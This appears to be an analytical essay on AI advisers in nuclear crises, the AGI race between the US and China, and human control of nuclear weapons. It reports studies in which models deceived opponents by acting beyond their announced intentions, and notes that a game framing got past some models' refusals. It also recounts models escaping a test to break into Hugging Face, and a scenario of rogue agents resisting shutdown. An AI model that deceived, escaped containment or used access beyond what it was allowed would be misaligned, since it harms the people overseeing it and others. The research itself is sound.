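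On 16 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and gathered a group of advisers later known as ExComm. Spy planes had photographed the missile sites, but the advisers greatly underestimated the number of Soviet troops on the island and did not know that those troops had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons. When a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba on 27 October, the advisers did not know that local officers had fired without Moscow's permission.

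An AGI with the same photographs could have warned that some of the rocket launchers in them might carry nuclear warheads, but it could not have learned from the photographs who had ordered the attack on the plane.

The advisers also had to interpret two messages from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The first offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The second, a day later, also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador who knew Khrushchev, thought Khrushchev would settle if he could say that he had saved Cuba. An AGI could have reasoned as Thompson did, but it would have needed Thompson's memories of Khrushchev, some of which he had probably never recorded in a diplomatic cable.

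At first, Kennedy's advisers mainly discussed an air strike. Over several days, more of them came to favour a naval blockade, partly because it gave Khrushchev time to back down. Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October. The crisis ended when Khrushchev agreed to remove the Soviet missiles from Cuba. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately promised to remove the US missiles from Turkey.

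### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

The most detailed evidence of how AI behaves in such a crisis comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

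Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. At nuclear levels, there was a 5% to 15% chance that an accident would push a move up by one to three steps. Only the side that had made the move knew it was an accident.

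In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in the fighting area. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, the kind that destroys cities. The table shows how often each model reached each level. Each model's game against itself counts twice because it played both sides.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use | Strategic threat | All-out nuclear war |
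|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column is misleading because it includes accidental escalation. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser nuclear move, while Gemini chose it once. Accidents may have inflated some of the other figures too.

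The models reasoned about deception and credibility without being told to. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, which built trust. At middle levels of escalation, which included the first nuclear steps, its actions exceeded its announcements 70% of the time. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time, and it called its reputation for unpredictability "a tool, not just a trait". In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold. GPT-5.2 then launched a nuclear attack on the last turn. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 had planned to exploit its reputation for restraint.

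That game had a deadline, and deadlines seemed to matter a lot. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, including threats to the regime's survival, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

Nuclear threats seldom worked. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level moves. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from symbolic gestures to surrender, but no model ever chose one. The mildest move they made was to return to their pre-crisis positions. An adviser that never offered concessions would not have proposed the deal to remove American missiles from Turkey, which helped end the Cuban missile crisis in 1962.

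The design of the games explains some of this. Territory went to whichever side escalated further, so a side that conceded lost territory immediately, and the rules offered no settlement that left both sides better off. The briefings also discouraged backing down. In the scenario where Gemini chose all-out war, the briefing said success required "decisive nuclear action" before the opponent could strike. But the rules did not force either side to use nuclear weapons. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, even though one side was slowly losing territory.

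### What makes a model favour intervention

A leader may also have to decide whether to start a war. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) told GPT-4o mini that it led a nuclear-armed power and asked it to rate its willingness to intervene from 0 to 100. The study used five scenarios, including a pre-emptive war and the defence of a partner, and set each of seven factors high or low, making 640 versions. The model answered each version 100 times, and its average score was 35. The table shows how much each factor changed the score.

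| Factor | Low and high settings | Effect of the high setting |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic support | 25% or 65% | +25.6 |
| Chance of victory | At most 30% or at least 70% | +22.9 |
| International condemnation | Limited or universal | −8.9 |
| Deaths among own troops | At most 1,000 or at least 10,000 | −7.6 |
| Economic loss | At most 2% or at least 5% of GDP | −6.5 |
| Civilian deaths | At most 5,000 or at least 10,000 | −5.7 |
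| Window of opportunity | Stable for a year or closing soon | +1.1 |

Chupilkin finds it concerning that civilian deaths had the smallest effect of the four costs. This is hard to judge because the settings for civilian deaths could differ by as little as a factor of two, while those for military deaths differed by at least a factor of ten. The effect of domestic support is more worrying. A leader should know if advice to attack depends on a favourable opinion poll.

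The choice of model mattered more than most of the factors. Chupilkin gave one scenario to five models, and the average score for willingness to invade ranged from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Strangely, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower when victory was likely. None of these models is current, and a newer one would need its own test.

### How the results have changed since 2024

Two studies from 2024 largely started this line of research. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had one model at a time play eight nations, which chose from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. Each of five models ran ten times in each of three scenarios. All the models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and for no clear reason. A version of GPT-4 without safety training took nuclear action in about 7% of its moves,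 once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in about 0.1% to 0.2% of their moves, while Claude 2 and the safety-trained GPT-4 never did.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a two-move game. The experts, in 48 teams, advised the US president in a crisis with China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game by simulating whole teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. The simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed with each other, even when the researchers told them to. Describing the advisers all as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference.

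Newer models seem much better at strategy. The models Payne tested kept track of reputations, tried to mislead their opponents and played differently under a deadline, whereas Rivera and colleagues saw mostly erratic escalation in older models. The two games had different rules, so the comparison is rough.

Newer models also rarely recommend nuclear use when someone simply asks them what to do. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, but chose a nuclear threat 8% to 22% of the time. On average, the models chose either nuclear use or a nuclear threat 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap may be appropriate, because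 states have different nuclear doctrines.

Models often gave different answers to the same question. The researchers asked each question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A president who saw only one answer would not know that the next might have been the opposite. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

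### From games to real advice

GPT-5.2's results differ widely across three of these experiments. It chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' experiment, but reached tactical nuclear use in 64% of its games in Payne's. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reports that the model launched nuclear weapons in at least 93% of runs.

Part of the gap arises because a long game offers many chances to use a weapon. If each of two players had a 2% chance of using one on each turn, about 48% of 16-turn games would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap probably comes from the set-up. Touchent presented the decision as a board game in which only one side had nuclear weapons and launching them guaranteed victory. The prompt mentioned no civilians and told the model that its leaders expected it to win. GPT-5.2's answer may show only that it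 could apply the rules of the game.

Models can often detect that a crisis is invented. In one of Payne's games, Claude justified its move by citing what "the scenario explicitly states". A model that treats nuclear war as a move in a game may or may not be more careful when advising a real president. Lamparth and colleagues found that telling GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the players were only role-playing made no significant difference, but newer models may react differently. Touchent reports that several models refused to discuss a nuclear strike when asked directly but answered when it was part of a game. An official in a real crisis could get past a refusal by presenting the crisis as a game, but might then get advice suited to winning a game.

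Small changes to a prompt can also change the result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs when its side was already winning. Adding an instruction to do all its reasoning in English raised this to 93%, while the same instruction for Japanese gave 37%. For *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the eight-nation game with a small model and added fewer than 50 words asking it to think about de-escalation. The average escalation score fell by 57%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But an official could probably also make a model more escalatory with an equally short instruction, and the study did not measure whether the less escalatory nations achieved their aims.

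People escalate in games too. Among the experts in the Taiwan exercise, teams that started aggressively had a 94% chance of taking aggressive action in the second move, and teams that started with de-escalation had a 65% chance. The models' figures were higher, at 98% to 100% after an aggressive start and 73% to 86% after de-escalation, though some differences could be due to chance. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players for comparison, so their results give a ministry more reason to test its own system, with its own prompts and files, than to conclude that AI is more warlike than people.

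### Whether AGI would calm a crisis

An AGI would not be tired on the twelfth day of a crisis or panic when an opponent shot down a plane. On the first morning of the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, it could have listed both a blockade and a trade of American missiles in Turkey for Soviet missiles in Cuba, along with the likely Soviet reply to each. It could also have argued for an option that advisers were all afraid to propose because they might look weak.

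AGI might also give leaders more time. Suppose a government has 15 minutes to respond to a missile warning, and its staff need eight minutes to check whether the warning is real. An AGI that checked it in one minute would leave the leader 14 minutes instead of seven. But the armed forces might come to expect a decision within two minutes. Rendall and colleagues warn that automating warfare would leave less time for decisions in a crisis. In December 1962, Kennedy said he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had had to act in the first 24 hours of the Cuban missile crisis. A fast adviser could have given him better options that day, but he and his advisers might still have needed the week to change their minds.

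A lack of emotion may not help an AI advise leaders in a crisis. Payne suggests that models treat nuclear weapons as ordinary tools partly because they lack the fear that Kennedy and Khrushchev felt. Elbaum and Panter note that leaders in a crisis need to grasp the non-material harm war does and put themselves in the opponent's place. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that earlier attempts to replace human players with computer models in American war games led to more "rational" play but also more nuclear use. An AGI would understand fear and could predict how it would affect a leader like Khrushchev, but it might not give the deaths of millions as much weight as a frightened president would. That would depend on how its developers had trained it.

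According to Rendall and colleagues, Payne also argued in 2018 that AI was ill-suited to tasks that need empathy and an understanding of context, and that a machine programmed to assume that people act rationally might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that the officials avoided. This criticism is fair for a machine with that assumption built in, but less convincing for language models. In Payne's own games, they discussed their opponents' pride, desperation and bluffing, though they often misjudged them. The criticism does not, by definition, apply to AGI.

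People made the same kind of mistake in September 1962, when an American intelligence estimate judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, partly because that would break with its past behaviour. An AGI might have reached the same conclusion from the same evidence, since Khrushchev took a risk that turned out badly for him.

Shared blind spots are a more serious danger. Suppose the intelligence agency, the military staff and the foreign ministry each have a one in ten chance of overlooking the short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss them is one in 1,000. If all three rely on the same model, it could be as high as one in ten. The president would then hear three confident briefings with no disagreement between them. ExComm's members argued for days, which helped move them away from an immediate air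 strike.

An opponent could also manipulate the AI adviser, for example by testing threats on a copy of the model and sending the one that most often led the copy to recommend giving way. Even without a copy, the opponent could learn how the model tends to respond, as the models in Payne's study learned to predict restraint from GPT-5.2.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said that people will stay in control of nuclear use. The table summarises their positions as of July 2026, from the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

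| State | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | A human will stay "in the loop" in all cases for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use (May 2026) |
| United Kingdom | Human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever AI its strategic systems use (2022) |
| France | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use (2022, noted again in 2026) |
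| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play a decisive role, with oversight by the top leadership (2026) |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024, jointly with the United States) |
| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons will remain under human control (February 2026) |
| Pakistan | Supports human control over decisions on nuclear use and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it |

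The 2012 American definition of "in the loop" requires a human operator to select and authorise each target. A human "on the loop" can stop the system, but the system can attack without that person's approval. The states have not agreed on definitions or on limits to how AI may be used, and the Arms Control Association reports no active talks between the major nuclear powers on how to enforce the principle. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automation, and Rendall and colleagues think such a system might appeal to a weaker state that is losing ground.

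China's pledge with the United States covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it would allow an AI adviser to do all the work that leads up to that decision. The American, British and French commitments also cover the information behind the decision, but they do not specify how much of it a person must check.

Suppose an AGI reports incoming missiles, judges that the attack is deliberate, offers three responses and predicts the enemy's reply to each. The president has six minutes and picks the second response. The government has arguably kept its promise of human control, since a human made the decision and officers will carry it out, but the machine supplied every fact the president used and chose the options. Rivera and colleagues warned in 2024 that officials might come to carry out a machine's proposals with little thought, effectively leaving it in charge. Automation bias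 makes this more likely, but even a president who distrusted the machine would be in much the same position with no other source to consult.

More explanation from a model would not necessarily help a leader. Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, three times as many as ExComm spoke in 43 hours of recorded meetings. Reading it all at 250 words a minute would take 52 hours, so a leader would need a summary, which the same system would probably write.

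During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy could look at the photographs, ask Thompson about Khrushchev and listen to his advisers argue. He and his advisers had agreed to bomb the responsible air-defence site if the Soviets shot down a spy plane, but when it happened he chose to wait. A president who depended wholly on an AGI could also refuse to follow its advice, but would have little basis for doing so except instinct. Governments could test for this dependence in exercises by asking the leader to name one important fact that had not come through the system.

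## What happens between states when several automate this work

Suppose country A has automated most of the research and drafting in its foreign ministry, intelligence service and military staff, while country B still relies mainly on people. A can revise a proposal in an hour, but B needs two days to consult its departments. If B has not replied by the next morning, A's officials may interpret the silence as a refusal or a sign that B is preparing to attack. If B automates too, the delay shrinks, but each side has to guess how good the other's systems are and what the other is doing with them.

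### RAND's five problems

In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND listed five national security problems that AGI could create. Mitre presented the list to a US Senate subcommittee a month later in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). Only some of the problems would follow from automating diplomacy, intelligence analysis and military planning.

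| Problem | Mitre's concern | Link to automating statecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive new weapons | A sudden advantage, such as a cyber-attack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate in kind | Weak, because the weapon would come from research, although planners would decide how to use it |
| Shifts in power | States that adopt AGI well gain influence over those that do not | Strong, because better planning, intelligence and bargaining are themselves sources of power |
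| Mass-destruction weapons for non-experts | A system that guides amateurs through the steps of making dangerous weapons | Very weak, because the danger depends on which systems the public can use |
| AI systems that act on their own | An AGI that escapes control and resists attempts to switch it off | Partial, because a ministry that connects a system to its secret files gives it more to misuse |
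| Instability | Fear of falling behind leads to arms build-ups or pre-emptive attacks | Strong, because rivals cannot easily see how much of each other's work is automated, or how well |

The problem of AI systems acting on their own has become less speculative since then. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an incident that OpenAI revealed in July 2026, in which models taking a cybersecurity test found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a popular AI site, to complete the test. If a foreign ministry's AI agent broke into another government's computers, that government might reasonably treat it as an attack by the ministry's country.

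NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a later talk by Mitre, adds that easing one problem can worsen another. For example, keeping the best models secret would deny them to terrorists but leave rival states unsure what the models can do.

### Whether the first state to build AGI would dominate

The argument that the first state with AGI would dominate the others has four premises: the state's lead is large enough, it turns that lead into power quickly, its rivals have no effective countermeasure, and nobody steals or copies the system. If each premise had a 70% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all four were true would be about 24%. A government might still race on those odds because the stakes would be so high.

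Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China if they stop it from evading export controls and from training its models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit from both measures. How large such a lead is depends on the pace of research. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast that a century of technological progress could take a decade. At that rate, a 12-month lead would equal ten years of research at the old pace.

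Turning research into power takes longer. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that AGI would have to do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and that this conversion might sometimes fail. *The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025) classes AGI as information technology, which has military effects only when someone connects it to hardware such as aircraft or pipelines. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025) adds that modern firepower would quickly destroy even excellent drones, so an army could fight only as fast as its factories replaced them.

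A foreign ministry could use a new AI system as soon as its officials had connected it to their files, without waiting for factories to produce new equipment. A state with a lead in AI might therefore benefit in negotiations and intelligence assessments before it benefits on the battlefield. However, an advantage in bargaining is much less than dominance, because a rival can always refuse to sign an agreement.

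Rivals would also have countermeasures, above all nuclear weapons. In an essay that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that AGI would not make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed state. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares war between great powers in the past to wrestling, where size and strength counted most. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome can win.

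To escape this, a state would have to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons before launch or intercept nearly all of them after it. Suppose the enemy has 200 weapons on submarines, on lorries and in bunkers, and an attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attack has about a 13% chance of destroying them all. Even at 99.9% per weapon, there would be an 18% chance that at least one survived. The attacker could not be sure of these figures, because nobody could rehearse the whole attack. The enemy could also add decoys, keep missile submarines in inland lakes or hide bombs in the attacker's own country.

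The chances might not be independent, because one cyber-attack on the enemy's command system could disable all 200 weapons at once. Fearon replies that states can isolate these systems from outside networks more rigorously. The effect of such an attack would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government.

Fearon admits having no answer if AGI could brainwash the people who control the weapons, but considers such powers fanciful. Fearon argues that we cannot usefully discuss policy if we may imagine any ability at all. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They compare people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. This is a serious objection to Fearon's claim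 that the argument covers superintelligence. It is a weaker objection to the claim about AGI roughly as capable as the best human experts, since those experts have not found a way to disarm a nuclear power.

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and Fearon accepts that early users of AGI might seize territory of marginal importance from other states. Better targeting could also help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Fearon guesses that once both sides had AGI, it would favour the defender, because attackers have to expose themselves when crossing open ground.

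Weisiger doubts that even a perfect strategist would easily beat a competent enemy. A brigade that chooses its river crossing at random will sometimes surprise the cleverest opponent. In 1940, Germany conquered France by deceiving the Allies about where its main attack would come, but if the Allies had recognised the deception sooner, they might have cut off and encircled the German army. An AGI might find the best gamble available and still lose. Weisiger adds that the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq for reasons other than a lack of military strength.

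A rival might also steal the system. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the RAND collection, writes that leading AI companies are far from ready to stop skilled state hackers. Brundage thinks other states would therefore stay close behind the leader, limited mainly by their computing power. In January 2026, Lin Junyang, who led the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. If the leader could run 10,000 copies of an AGI desk officer, a state that stole it and had a hundredth of the computing power could run 100. That would be a severe handicap in weapons research, but a foreign ministry might need fewer than 100 such experts on any one country.

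Lasting dominance over another nuclear power seems unlikely unless AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, but governments may still act as if it were likely. Weisiger expects preventive war to be improbable to the extent that leaders accept these arguments. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

### Whether a faster race would be safer

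Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, when states know something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. Kreps builds on the security dilemma, in which a state that cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive assumes the worst and arms itself, which alarms the rival. Faster progress would shorten this period of doubt. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to simulate how others would interpret a blockade or a sanction. They would keep their own systems but could agree on common assumptions and formats to make their forecasts comparable.

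Whether moving faster lowers the total risk depends on how it changes the risk in each year. If the chance of a disastrous miscalculation is 2% a year, the total is about 33% over 20 years but only about 10% over five. If racing to finish in five years raises the yearly risk to 8%, the total is about 34%, roughly the same as taking 20 years at the lower risk.

Kreps's argument depends heavily on the assumption of moderate transparency, such as published test results and visible use of computing power, which a race would probably undermine. Brundage expects competition to make cooperation harder, as do Rendall and colleagues, who also expect it to promote secrecy. Kreps acknowledges that a state that opens up may lose out to one that does not. Rivals whose forecasts rested on the same assumptions could also share blind spots, as can agencies that rely on the same model.

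Rendall and colleagues warn that a state that starts a race to AGI may lose it. A race could also lead to war, because a state that expects to fall permanently behind has a reason to attack while it still can. They also give reasons why it might not attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyber-attacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing data centres in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power. A state might still take that risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so a race would also aggravate the dispute over the island, which already threatens to cause a war.

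The third danger is that people lose control of AI, because developers in a hurry have less time to make it safe. Brundage already sees signs of haste. Companies sometimes used to hold finished models back for many months, but by 2025 they typically reported only a few days or weeks of outside testing. The most careless developer may determine the result for everyone. If ten projects each had an independent 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous system, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one did.

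One argument for racing, made by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, is that the leader could use part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack first and Washington would treat safety as an important goal. They doubt that the current administration would treat it as one.

The simplest model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* is a prisoner's dilemma. The United States and China would achieve the most growth by cooperating, but whatever one does, the other does better by sabotaging it. A separate RAND model suggests that incentives will continue to favour acceleration.

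The table gives a simple example of how the danger of losing control might change this. The middle column shows what two states gain from racing or holding back. The last column subtracts an expected loss of 2 from each state's gain if either races, because an uncontrolled AI would threaten both.

| Choices | Gains without the shared danger | Gains with the shared danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
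| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, −2 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | −1 each |

Without the shared danger, each state gains by racing whatever the other does. With the danger, a state that trusts its rival to hold back should do the same, because holding back is then worth 3 and racing only 2, but a state that expects its rival to race should still race, because racing is then worth −1 and holding back −2. Persuading leaders that the danger is real would therefore help, but they would also need some way to check that their rivals are holding back.

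Such checks have a discouraging record. Dumbacher observes that chemical and nuclear weapons have binding treaties and inspectors, while cyber operations have only voluntary rules and automation has none. Dumbacher attributes the difference to whether a technology is a physical weapon. But autonomous weapons are physical weapons too, and they have only a political declaration, so it may matter more whether inspectors can see and count what is being regulated.

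States can take some measures without an agreement. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing safety research with rivals, just as the United States told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

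### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND has tested how officials might respond to an AGI crisis in a series of two-hour exercises. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by late 2025, and its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the total in the hundreds. In a typical run, 10 to 16 people play senior American officials advising the president. A briefer presents a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead, the group discusses it, and then the crisis changes, usually for the worse.

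*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then an American company said it had already reached AGI and asked for government support. Players often recommended investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving AI laboratories access to classified data. Those most worried about China wanted to speed up American work or hinder the Chinese programme, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

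Players had no quick way to check whether the company's claim or China's timetable was credible, or whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Those who believed it would favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Belief in a first-mover advantage may therefore affect policy long before anyone knows whether it is correct.

In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran a scenario called Robot Insurgency four times, with 50 players in total. It begins with a cyber-attack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators blame AI agents that have escaped control, spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

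The best response depended on who had launched the attack. If it was China, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese moves around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They could not do both, and the only measures that made sense in either case were defensive, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be infected.

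The players wanted experts who could analyse an unfamiliar AI system within days, a way to shut down selected machines without shutting down everything, and a plan written in advance. They thought some of the expertise would have to come from AI companies. AGI could speed up the analysis, but a government that suspected a rogue AI might hesitate to rely on another AI to investigate it.

Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and in one run almost all the players were analysts, most of them junior. More importantly, everyone played an American official. The exercises therefore show what Americans might recommend, but not how Beijing would react or whether it would believe that a rogue AI was to blame. RAND has since widened the series. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario about an AI-generated virus, run with 119 participants.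 *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members.

### Chinese views of AGI

In January 2025, *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Chinese armed forces, published an article on AGI and warfare by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University. Hu designed the Chinese military's first large computer war-gaming system. Rong and Hu accept that AGI would reduce miscalculation, but they do not expect it to end war, because not all wars begin with a mistake, and because AGI is hard to understand and could make leaders overconfident.

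Rong and Hu expect AGI to favour the attacker, which would make striking first the best form of defence. Fearon guesses the opposite, but even if he is right, that may not be enough to keep the peace if Chinese planners believe AGI favours the attacker. Rong and Hu also worry that states that are behind will deploy immature weapons. They cite the 2024 experiment in which language models playing eight nations sometimes launched nuclear attacks, and conclude that AI must stay under human control. They urge China to guard against a surprise attack by an adversary's AGI.

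The article shows that senior military academics were thinking about these dangers, but it was a single newspaper essay, not a statement of government policy. Chinese military writing on AI later turned to more practical matters, such as using language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Official documents are harder to interpret because the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". A plan to promote it might involve building a machine that equals humans or putting chatbots in factories. In October 2025, Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, argued that AGI had become central to Beijing's strategy, but much of the evidence fits "general-purpose AI" better. Rong and Hu avoided the problem by writing the Chinese term once and then using the English letters "AGI".

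China's "AI+" plan of August 2025 is mainly about adoption, with targets of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's goal is AGI. CNAS concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI work the way it does in Silicon Valley.

Statements from the second half of 2026 have not settled whether China is racing to AGI. In July, Xi Jinping gave a speech presenting China as the leader of a new global AI order. CSIS interprets the speech as declaring that China intends to dominate the United States in an AI race, but a country can seek to lead in rules and exports without racing to AGI. In October, Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence, at least in public. They quote Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher,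 who thinks the story of such a race comes almost entirely from American-linked groups. He has acknowledged that he cannot see into China's defence sector, where a secret programme would most likely be.

American leaders have been more explicit. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and in September 2026 President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues fear that such talk could push China into the race that Americans believe is already under way. However, the US government has loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which is surprising if it believes the two countries are racing.

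Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. An AGI interpreting in those talks could translate *tongyong rengong zhineng* as either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", but if a Chinese official had left the term vague on purpose, it would have to keep the English vague too.

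## Whether such a system is plausible

Governments are already preparing for AGI, although experts disagree about whether anyone can build it. Some researchers think it exists now, and others expect it if progress continues. Others think present methods lack something essential, or doubt that there is a single general ability for a machine to have. These are different kinds of claim, so evidence against one may not count against the others.

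### The claim that AGI has arrived

In early 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that current language models already amount to AGI by reasonable standards. According to Erika Johnson's summary for the university, they judge machines as we judge people, by increasingly demanding tiers of evidence. The first tier is basic literacy and conversation. In a Turing test reported in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the real humans. The second tier requires gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. The researchers argue that the leading models have passed the first two tiers and that AGI does not require the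 third.

The article's strongest argument is that AI should be judged by the same standards as people. People have false memories and know little about most subjects, and some, like Stephen Hawking, have been unable to move or speak unaided, yet nobody denies that they are intelligent. Since the article appeared, AI has also produced work that arguably belongs in the top tier, such as the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations.

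*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The difference matters to a foreign ministry because a person can have general intelligence and still be unable to draft a treaty, read Arabic or plan a river crossing, but a system that can do any cognitive task a human can must be able to do all three. Chen and colleagues do not require machines to master every task, so they defend a weaker claim than the one most predictions about diplomats and analysts depend on.

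Some people in the industry make the same claim about newer models. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman said AGI was here when the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a more guarded view from Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. He calls Anthropic's Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", meaning that it is excellent at some tasks and poor at others that seem no harder. A system that is poor at some tasks still fails the test of "any cognitive task".

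### Continued progress and missing ingredients

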